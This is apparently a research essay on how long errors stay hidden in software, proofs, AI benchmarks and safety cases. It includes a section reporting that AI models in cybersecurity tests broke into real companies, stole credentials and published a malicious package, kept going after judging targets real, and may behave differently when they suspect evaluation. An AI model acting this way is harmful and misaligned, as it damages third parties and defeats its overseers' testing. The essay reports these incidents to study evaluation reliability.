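AI is probably shortening the time that new errors stay hidden in heavily searched software. The number of faults found in a year is roughly the discovery rate times the number still hidden. The number hidden in Linux cannot have tripled within a few releases, so a three- or fourfold rise in discoveries implies a similar rise in the discovery rate. If that rate applied to every fault and lasted, the mean of 4.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured for kernel vulnerabilities would fall to between 1.2 and 1.6 years. This is a rough guess, because some of the extra faults may be in new code, and AI tools may speed up the discovery of easy faults much more than that of hard ones.

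The old averages understate how long past errors stayed hidden, because they left out errors that nobody had yet found, such as the two in OpenSSL, but they may overstate how long future errors will stay hidden. There is no reliable estimate yet of how far off they are in either case. For errors introduced today in Linux or OpenSSL, a typical hiding time of one or two years seems more plausible than the four to seven years measured for OpenSSL before 2021, but a small share could stay hidden for decades.

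Much less has changed for artifacts that few people have searched with AI. Researchers have used it to search the proof kernels of Rocq and Lean and the classification of finite simple groups, but most of the mathematical literature has had at best a quick automated screening. Nobody appears to have published a comparable search of seL4 or CompCert, whose unproved code would suit the same tools, or of the handwritten security proofs in cryptography. Outsiders cannot search the designs of commercial processors because the makers keep them secret, and a maker that searched its own designs might not publish the result. For all these less-searched artifacts, how long errors stayed hidden in the past is still the best guide, and the first thorough search will probably find a batch of old errors at once.

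## What does a period without reported errors prove?

A storage company whose verified file system has gone a year without reported errors can work out how much that year should raise its confidence that the system has no serious errors. To do this, it needs to estimate the chance that the system contained a serious error at the start and how quickly people find such errors.

### One possible error

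In a hypothetical group of 300 newly accepted artifacts, 100 contain one serious error each. These errors stay hidden for seven years on average, and each hidden error has the same chance of being found every year, about 13%. After one year, people have found 13 of the errors. The other 287 artifacts have no reported errors, but 87 of them still contain one, so the chance that any one of them contains an error is 87/287, or 30%. After seven years, 237 artifacts have no reported errors and 37 of them still contain one, so the chance is 16%.

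The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the artifact contained a serious error at the start, *r* the discovery rate and *t* the number of quiet years. The share of errors still hidden after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718, and the mean hiding time is 1/*r*. A share *p* *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> of all artifacts is quiet despite an error, and a share 1 − *p* is quiet because there is nothing to find. The chance that a quiet artifact contains an error is therefore

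*p* *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p* *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>).

| Quiet years | Chance of an error, mean hiding time 7 years | Chance of an error, mean hiding time 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 27% | 16% |
| 7 | 16% | 1.5% |
| 14 | 6% | 0.05% |

These inputs are only illustrative, and they describe different kinds of artifact. One third is the share of mathematics papers in which Bergman found an error, while seven years is the mean time that OpenSSL's vulnerabilities stayed hidden. The calculation also assumes a steady amount of use and searching, since a year in which nobody looked leaves the chance at 33%. If the discovery rate changes, the rates for each year are added together. For example, if the rate is 1/7 for six years and better search tools raise it to 1/2 in the seventh, *rt* is 1.36 and the chance is 11%.

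Years without a reported error lower the chance of a hidden one much less if an error was likely from the start. If *p* is 95% and the mean time to find an error is seven years, the chance that there is one is still 87% after seven years without a report. The Linux kernel certainly contains errors, so it is more useful to ask how often the remaining ones will cause trouble.

### Faults that show up once in 5,000 years

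The formula uses the same discovery rate for every error, so it understates the chance that an error remains after a long period without reports. If a tenth of errors take an average of 100 years to find and the rest take an average of seven, the chance that an error remains after seven years without reports is 18%, compared with 16% under the formula. After 30 years it is 4%, compared with 0.7%. A study of past errors could easily miss this difference in discovery rates, because a 20-year record would include only 18% of the errors that take an average of 100 years to find.

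Real programs have a much wider spread. In 1984 Ed Adams published a study that traced each reported failure in nine of IBM's most widely used software products to its origin. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprinted his figures, grouped by how often each fault would cause a failure for one user. The last column below is an addition, calculated from the first.

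| One failure per … years of use | Share of faults | Share of failures | Still hidden after 100 years of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% | 98% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% | 94% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% | 82% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% | 53% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% | 14% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% | under 0.1% |

About a third of the faults (31% to 34% in each of the nine products) would each show up only about once in 5,000 years of use. A year of use means one installation running for a year, so 1,000 customers with one installation each would together run into a given one of these faults about once every five years.

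If IBM had removed each fault the first time it caused a failure, 81% of the faults would still have been there after 100 years of use, but the program would have failed 88% less often than at the start. A long period without failures is therefore good evidence that a program rarely fails, but poor evidence that few faults are left. The number of remaining faults matters more for security, because an attacker can deliberately create the rare conditions that trigger them.

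Adams's data are old and few, but still valuable because most collections of faults don't record how much people used the software. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that IBM had this information because it charged customers by machine usage.

Program structure helps explain the spread. If a program reaches a faulty line only after ten yes-or-no decisions, each with a half chance of going the right way, it runs that line on average once in 1,024 attempts. With 20 decisions, it runs the line about once in a million attempts. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) tested this idea on a 10,000-line program written for the European Space Agency. The rates at which the program's parts ran came close to the curve produced by multiplying many probabilities together, although the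 fit was poor at the extremes.

### A ceiling on the failure rate

Nobody knows the failure rates of faults that are still hidden. *A conservative theory for long term reliability growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives a way to predict reliability without them. A fault that often causes failures will probably have shown itself already, and one that almost never does adds little to the overall failure rate, so the worst hidden faults are those that cause failures at some rate in between.

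A fault that causes *r* failures per year of use has a chance *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> of staying hidden for *t* years of use. If someone removes it at its first failure, it adds on average *r* *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> to the program's failure rate after that time. For *t* = 100, this gives:

| One failure per … years of use | Chance that the fault is still there | Expected failures per 1,000 years of use |
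|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.005 |
| 50 | 14% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 200 | 61% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.9 |

The last column is highest when *r* = 1/*t*, here one failure per 100 years. (In calculus terms, the slope of *r* *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>(1 − *rt*), which is zero at that point.) At the peak the fault contributes (1/*t*) × *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 1/(*e* *t*). A program that started with *N* faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

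*N* / (*e* *t*).

A program with ten faults and 100 years of use should thus fail at most 10/(2.718 × 100) = 0.037 times a year, or once in 27 years of use. Ten faults spread like those in Adams's table would cause about one failure in 96 years, so the bound is too high by a factor of three or four in this case. Bishop and Bloomfield showed in 2003 that one can lower this bound by a factor of two or three for complex software if failure rates follow the curve they found.

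The bound limits an average, so an individual program can do worse. It also requires an estimate of *N*, which engineers usually base on the program's size and which may be badly wrong. But it can be calculated without knowing the failure rates and, according to the 1996 paper, it agrees with a wide range of industrial data.

The bound is inversely proportional to use, so a tenfold improvement can take ten times as much use. The usual target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even for a system with a single fault, the bound reaches that level only after 368 million hours of use, or 42,000 years.

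### What a test can show without other knowledge

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. They treated all failure rates as equally likely before the test. The quiet run makes high rates less plausible, and averaging over the rates that remain gives a chance of

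*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

that the program will run for another *t* hours without failing. When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, this is one half. After 1,000 quiet hours there are even odds of another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of another 10,000.

An even chance of running for a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of testing first, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine or 114 years on a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini allow that software this reliable may exist. They mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody could have known this from testing before the switches went into service.

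They admit that total ignorance is unrealistic, so they also calculated what a tester would have to believe beforehand. To conclude from a thousand-hour test that a system has even odds of surviving a million hours, the tester must already have thought the odds were nearly even. In one of their examples, the test raises the tester's belief from 46% to 50%.

A good record for the method used to build the program gives only limited assurance about the program itself. If *n* earlier projects all succeeded and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes give 90%, and it takes 98 to reach 99%. Few methods for building critical software have been used on 98 comparable projects, let alone on 98 that have each had enough use to show that they succeeded.

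These results change a great deal if the program may have no faults. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, compared their model with Littlewood and Strigini's. If *x* is the chance that a fault stays hidden through one period, the chance that it first appears in the next period of the same length is *x*(1 − *x*), which is never more than 1/4. A program that started with one fault therefore has at least a 75% chance of getting through the second period, compared with 50% in Littlewood and Strigini's model. If there was only a one in ten chance that the program started with a fault, the minimum rises to 97.5%. If the second period is also 100 times as long as the first, the minimum is still about 90%, while Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 1%.

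Nearly all of that difference comes from the belief that nine programs in ten have no fault. Bishop and Bloomfield concede that the belief is hard to justify, and suggest testing as if the program had one fault even when people strongly believe it has none.

### Reasoning from the worst case

An assessor can rarely defend an exact probability for every possible failure rate, but may be able to defend one or two statements, such as "I am two-thirds sure that this program has no serious error." *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only those statements. It considers every set of starting beliefs that fits them and reports the least favourable result (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues began with an expert who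 makes a single uncertain claim. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have since extended the method to programs that may be free of faults and to systems that replace older ones.

The assessor who is two-thirds sure provides a simple case. Write *x* again for the chance that an error, if there is one, stays hidden through the quiet period. The chance that one surfaces in the next period of the same length is

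*x*(1 − *x*) / (2 + *x*).

This is 4% for *x* = 0.1, 10% for *x* = 0.45 and 3% for *x* = 0.9, and it never exceeds 10.1%. The same limit holds for a mixture of easy and hard errors. The assessor can therefore put the risk for the next period at no more than about 10% without knowing the discovery rate.

The limit is lower for a shorter future period. After seven years without a reported error, the chance that one surfaces in the eighth is at most 2.1%. But the worst-case chance that the program contains an error is still 33%, however long the period without reports, because the error might be one that almost never surfaces. So this evidence can justify relying on an artifact for another year, but it gives little support to the claim that the artifact is correct.

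*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this idea to aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, while an aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification. That many test flights can't show that the type will be safe for its whole life, but they may give enough confidence for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then supports a claim about the next six, when the fleet is larger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars, in which the company expands their use in stages.

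The stages must not grow too fast. If the next stage involves ten times as much use as there has been so far without reported errors, the 10% limit for the assessor who is two-thirds sure rises to 26%. The method also leaves some risk with the first users, who rely on the system when there is least experience of it.

Better evidence from before the quiet period can replace many years of waiting. An assessor who starts out 95% sure that there is no serious error, and sees one quiet year, can put the risk for the second year at no more than 1.3%. The assessor who started out two-thirds sure would need almost 12 quiet years to reach the same figure for the following year. The higher starting confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a machine-checked proof or the record of similar products. The clean record of the proved parts of CompCert and seL4 is evidence of this kind.

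### When quiet years count for less

All these calculations assume that people keep using the artifact in the same way. A new use can run parts of a program that the old use rarely ran. In Bishop and Bloomfield's test program, a different mix of inputs made some parts run ten times as often or a tenth as often. Time alone can also change the conditions. In the exchange that Jones contributed to, Peter Ladkin asked what earlier tests show about how a 32-bit Unix system will work in 2038, when many such systems will run out of room for the date. Those tests provide evidence about 2038 only if the testers set the clock forward.

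Old evidence can keep some of its value after a change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. Their assessor starts out 80% sure that the car fails in at most one traffic situation in 10,000 in either season, and 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer situations without failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer situations. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this to 89.9%.

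In that example, 1,000 winter situations were worth about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving would have added little, because the limit depends on the assessor's initial beliefs, including the 10% doubt about summer. The calculation also assumes the car's software stays the same, and the researchers have left software updates for later work.

The second assumption is that a fault reveals itself and that someone reports it. Nicely, for example, took months to trace his wrong result to the Pentium. If a fault causes ten failures before anyone identifies it, 100 years of use count as ten in Bishop and Bloomfield's method, which makes the bound ten times higher. Ordinary use would hardly ever have exposed the weak Debian keys or Spectre, so *r* was close to zero for them, and years of use without reports were almost no evidence that the faults were absent. A fault also goes unreported if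 an attacker finds it and keeps it secret.

Searchers must also be independent. If ten reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting an error and work independently, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 times. If none of them reports an error, a 33% starting chance that one exists falls to 0.05%. But if one error in five is of a kind that all ten overlook, the chance falls only to 9%, and more reviewers of the same sort can't lower it further. The twelve AI reviews of the Manin constant proof may have had this weakness. Tests of a single program can be linked in the same way, since similar inputs may miss the same fault. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even very slight links can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

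Finally, the artifact has to stay the same. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most of the failures he studied came from attempts to fix earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini say the only way to become confident that a fix has introduced no new fault is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure from the fix. If developers patch a program every month, its newest code never has more than a month of use without a reported error, even when the oldest parts have gone years without one.

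## How soon do AI evaluation results turn out to be wrong?

If no one finds an error in an AI evaluation result for a year, confidence in the result should rise. How much it should rise depends on how likely an error was at the start and how quickly people find such errors. Audits of published AI tests give a rough idea of both.

### Where an error can hide

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring, which lets people compare AI models. A score depends on at least six things, and each of them can hide an error:

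- **Questions.** MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, has an econometrics question about an "equation 16" that appears nowhere in it, as Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, point out.
- **Answer key.** The key to one of MMLU's logic questions accepts (*F* ∧ *L*) ∧ ¬*C* and rejects *F* ∧ *L* ∧ ¬*C*, although the two formulas are equivalent.
- **Scoring code.** Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a program that expects the answer "4" and marks "$4.00" as wrong.
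- **Test environment.** KernelBench, which tests whether models can write code for graphics chips, left the correct results in the chip's memory, where a model's program could read them.
- **Effort to draw out the model's ability.** A model that solves a task in one attempt out of ten has a 10% chance of passing if the testers allow one attempt, and a 65% chance if they allow ten.
- **Behaviour under test.** A model that concludes that nothing around it is real may act differently from how it would act for a customer.

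The KernelBench example comes from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which examined ten popular benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. The researchers checked whether a model could complete each task if and only if it had the ability being tested, and whether the scoring code reported success only when the model had completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults of the first kind and seven had faults of the second, and either kind could distort scores.

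The table lists nine tests with dates. Zhu and colleagues supplied the figures for WebArena, τ-bench, KernelBench and SWE-Lancer. Others had already noticed some of the faults in these benchmarks, so the intervals may be too long.

| Test | Published or first used | Fault reported | Time between | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 2023 | About 3 years | Scores in virology about 30 points too low |
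| WebArena (tasks on websites) | July 2023 | July 2025 | 2 years | Scores 5.2% too high |
| τ-bench (customer service) | June 2024 | July 2025 | 13 months | A program that did nothing scored 38% on airline tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | At least 16% of tasks faulty |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 months | About 29% of chemistry and biology answers doubtful |
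| KernelBench | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months | Scores 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months | 100% possible without completing any task |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder programming tasks) | 2025 | 2026 | At least 8 months | About 30% of tasks faulty |
| Anthropic's break-in tests | January 2026 or earlier | July 2026 | At least 6 months | Models attacked real organisations |

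Some tasks in τ-bench are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline does not allow anyone to change. The right response is to leave the booking alone, so the scoring code counted an empty answer as a success. As a result, a program that returned only empty answers beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

### Questions with wrong answers

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all the questions contain an error. In virology, the worst subject, 57 of the 100 questions had errors, often because the answer key listed a wrong answer to a simple question. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the virology questions overall, but between 86% and 93% on those without errors.

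The errors clearly distorted these scores, but the evidence that they distorted the ranking is weaker. One version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to first in virology when only the 43 sound questions were counted, but the models in fifth place were just one question behind the leaders.

Another of the reported changes must have a different cause. GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when Gema and colleagues counted only sound questions. Even if GPT-4 had matched the answer key on every faulty question, at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty to cause that drop, which is far more than in virology. An error in the scoring or the answer format seems more likely.

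By 2024 the best models did so well on tests like MMLU that researchers wanted harder ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from experts in many fields. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (bohaska, 2025) reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, found published evidence against 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The benchmark's organisers then did their own check and put the rate at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question.

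There were so many errors partly because the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check it fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also blamed the incentive used to build the benchmark, which favoured questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models answer 90% of the other 950 correctly. If the organisers keep only the questions on which the key marks the models wrong, they keep 95 sound questions and all or nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of questions with wrong answers rises from 5% to about 34%.

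### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real bug in an open-source program and asks it to fix the bug. The model passes if its fix passes hidden tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI published the best 500 in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many faulty problems still got through.

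OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests called a function named `get_annotation`, but the description did not mention that name. A model that fixed the bug but chose another name would fail.

These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure further progress. The 362 problems that the auditors did not examine may also contain faults, particularly tests that accept wrong repairs, because the auditors had no reason to check problems that a model had solved. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which wrong repairs passed the tests on 5.2% of the problems.

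OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recall parts of some problems or their solutions. The problems and solutions are public, and the models had evidently seen some of them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to release notes that revealed a requirement the problem didn't state. The faulty tests were latent errors from August 2024. The leak of answers into training data is closer to obsolescence, because a benchmark that scores one model fairly can inflate the score of a later model that has seen more of the answers.

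In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that advice less than ten months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents working with a researcher had found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, and software engineers had found faults in 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The best score on these tasks was 80.3%. If 30% are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. In others, a model may have guessed a requirement the task didn't state or seen the solution in training. Broken tasks can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is, and the total score doesn't show which effect is larger.

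A benchmark may stay in use after people find faults in it. Epoch AI, a research group, labels SWE-bench Verified as flawed on its page for the benchmark, but still runs 484 of the 500 problems. Finding faults before publication saves effort. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while its developers were still working on it, and reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 points.

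### Break-in tests with an open internet connection

Before releasing its models, Anthropic tests how well they can break into computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find a secret piece of text on another machine in a fictional company's network. For exercises built by Irregular, Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) revealed that the machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

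Several models then attacked real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. In four runs it took passwords and other access credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. It recognised each time that the company was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Within an hour, 15 outside machines had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to enter the company's database.
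- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching the records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, and by 24 July it had found these three incidents, the earliest from April. But the search had missed a set of runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

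The fault was therefore present for at least about six months before anyone noticed it. Neither company has published when it began. Anthropic started running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, so the fault cannot have lasted much longer than 17 months in its tests.

The problem took about a day to find once someone searched for it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the evidence had been in the transcripts, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of them after a test and relied largely on the environment's configuration to contain the models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to make sure each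 exercise can be solved.

### A conclusion that lasted six weeks

Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation of the incidents. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. In September, after more thorough experiments, it withdrew much of this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

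Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI attack, giving it stronger evidence that the internet was real. It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the PyPI route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

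The research model's good behaviour may have been luck. When Anthropic reran parts of its transcript, the model usually continued the attack. The earlier comparison used only one run of this model, which isn't enough to show how often it would stop.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no sign of behaviour this severe. None had included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models records that, after the incidents, the company raised its published assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". The error that led to this change was in a test environment and had nothing to do with scoring.

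### When a low score is a fact about the set-up

If a safety case argues that a model cannot do something dangerous, an evaluation that underestimates the model is more harmful than one that overestimates it. A correctly scored success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it the wrong tools, too little time or too few attempts.

Suppose a model scores 70% on a reasoning test with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to that model. The lower score would correctly measure the model's performance in the standard set-up and would be useful for comparing models under equal conditions. But anyone who concluded from it that the model could not solve the remaining 30% would be wrong, and would learn this only if someone tried the adapted set-up.

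Tests can also run out of difficult tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit from the results. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

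An evaluation set-up that once worked can become out of date. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied on live websites, and when their pages changed, its scoring code no longer recognised some successes. This lowered scores on its web-browser tasks by 28%. Changes to a set-up can also raise scores. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its set-up for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a higher score after that date does not necessarily mean a better model.

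Errors of this kind are especially likely to stay hidden, because finding them requires someone to test the same model again with more effort, and by then most testers have moved on to a newer one. If nobody retests the old model, the wrong result never appears in a list of errors.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a test with sound questions, correct scoring and a generous set-up can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Anthropic rebuilt the PyPI incident as a simulation and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models were willing to only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

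The 30% may therefore overstate how often the models would cause harm on real systems. But it would understate the danger if they behaved well in some of the other runs because they suspected a test. Some evidence suggests that what a model is told about its audience affects its answers. Anthropic interrupted copies of Mythos 5 at various points in the incident to ask whether their actions might cause real harm. The copies acknowledged that they might in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that operators would not read.

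In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models recognised the evaluation. More runs of the same test can't settle this, because both explanations predict the same good score.

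Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic trains its models in many simulated environments, so it thinks they may tend to assume they are in a simulation when unsure. If so, a model that is reckless only in simulations is not safe, because it may mistake a real situation for one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

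### Why these errors seem to surface quickly

The nine intervals in the table have a median of about eight months and a mean of about 13 months, though two of them are lower bounds. Both averages are much shorter than the four to seven years typical of OpenSSL's vulnerabilities, or the 12-year median for errors in mathematical proofs.

Part of the difference is real, because developers run popular benchmarks on each new model and many people study the results. Better models also make faulty tasks easier to spot. Suppose 16% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass. If a model solves 40% of the sound tasks, about a quarter of its failures are on faulty ones. If a later model solves 95% of the sound tasks, the share is about 80%, and an auditor who reads its failures will find the faults almost at once. People therefore tend to find the faults late, when models already solve nearly all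 the sound tasks and the benchmark has informed many decisions.

Short records explain some of the rest. Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, so none of its errors can yet have stayed hidden for two years. MMLU, the oldest benchmark in the table, has the longest interval, as right-censoring would produce. The list also favours popular benchmarks that outsiders can inspect. Anthropic's break-in tests were private, and a fault in them went unnoticed for at least six months, although it took only a day to find once someone looked.

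Eight months is also a long time compared with how long a model stays current. METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic described the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, less than three months later. An error in that evaluation that stayed hidden for the typical eight months would have been found only after Mythos 5 had stopped being the company's newest model of its kind.

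Zhu and colleagues' finding gives a starting chance of at least 70% that a popular agent benchmark has a fault that could distort its scores. If such faults stay hidden for a year on average, the formula for quiet periods puts the chance at 46% after one year without a reported fault and 10% after three, though few benchmarks stay in use for three years. Faults in a company's private test may be found much more slowly, because hardly anyone outside can examine it, and a year without a reported fault would then be weaker evidence that the test is sound.

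## How long are safety cases and certificates trusted today?

Faults in AI tests can take months to surface, and by then the tested model may have a successor. Older industries limit this kind of risk by requiring reviews of the safety arguments or certificates for oil platforms, nuclear reactors and encryption products after a set number of years.

### Platforms and reactors

The UK introduced safety cases for oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the company responsible to thoroughly review its safety case within five years of the regulator first accepting it. *Thorough Reviews*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, adds that each later review is due within five years of the last. The safety case lasts as long as the installation,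 and each review is meant to confirm that it is still "fundamentally sound".

These rules treat obsolescence and latent errors separately. To deal with obsolescence, the company has to revise the case whenever necessary to match the current state of the platform. The thorough review covers the whole case, including unchanged parts, so it can also catch errors present from the start. A revision does not restart the five-year period, because the regulator then assesses only the changed parts. HSE suggests including staff in the review who neither operate the installation nor maintain its case. It can also order an early review, for example if it suspects that the case no longer reflects conditions on the platform.

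The five-year interval seems to be an administrative choice. Regulations from 1992 made companies resubmit their safety cases every three years. A 2005 reform replaced resubmission with the review every five years, largely to save paperwork and free inspectors for other work. Neither interval was based on a measurement of how long errors stay hidden in safety cases.

UK nuclear sites usually review their safety cases every ten years. The site licence, as quoted in an inspection guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), requires arrangements for "periodic and systematic" review. NEI Magazine describes the ten-yearly review as a comprehensive study of plant safety. The operator must deal with the findings through an approved plan, and ONR then regards the safety case as revalidated until the next review.

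The International Atomic Energy Agency also recommends ten years. According to its 2013 guide on these reviews, safety standards and scientific knowledge are likely to change in that time, equipment ages, and small modifications add up. Nearly all of these reasons concern obsolescence, and they would support eight or twelve years just as well.

ONR can order a review at any time, and inspections can reveal problems that the ten-year review would catch far too late. In March 2018, the operator EDF shut down a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland for a planned inspection of its graphite core. Cracks were forming faster than EDF's model had predicted, and the reactor stayed shut until August 2020.

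### Certificates for security products

US federal agencies that use encryption must use modules validated under a standard called FIPS 140. According to *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, a module validated under the current version stays on the active list for five years, then moves to a historical list. Agencies should not buy modules on the historical list for new systems, but they may keep using those they have if they decide the risk is acceptable.

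The five-year limit took effect in February 2017 under a November 2015 policy, which the certification consultancy Corsec reproduces. NIST does not appear to have derived the limit from data on errors. Faults in OpenSSL typically stayed hidden for four to seven years, so many faults present at validation would still be hidden when the certificate expired five years later.

NIST also offers a shorter certificate for a lighter check. In June 2024 it began giving two-year interim validations to modules waiting for review. A vendor can add three years by submitting further documents for a fuller review, according to California's health data agency, HCAI. Few other rules base how long a result is trusted on how thoroughly it was checked, although doing so makes good sense.

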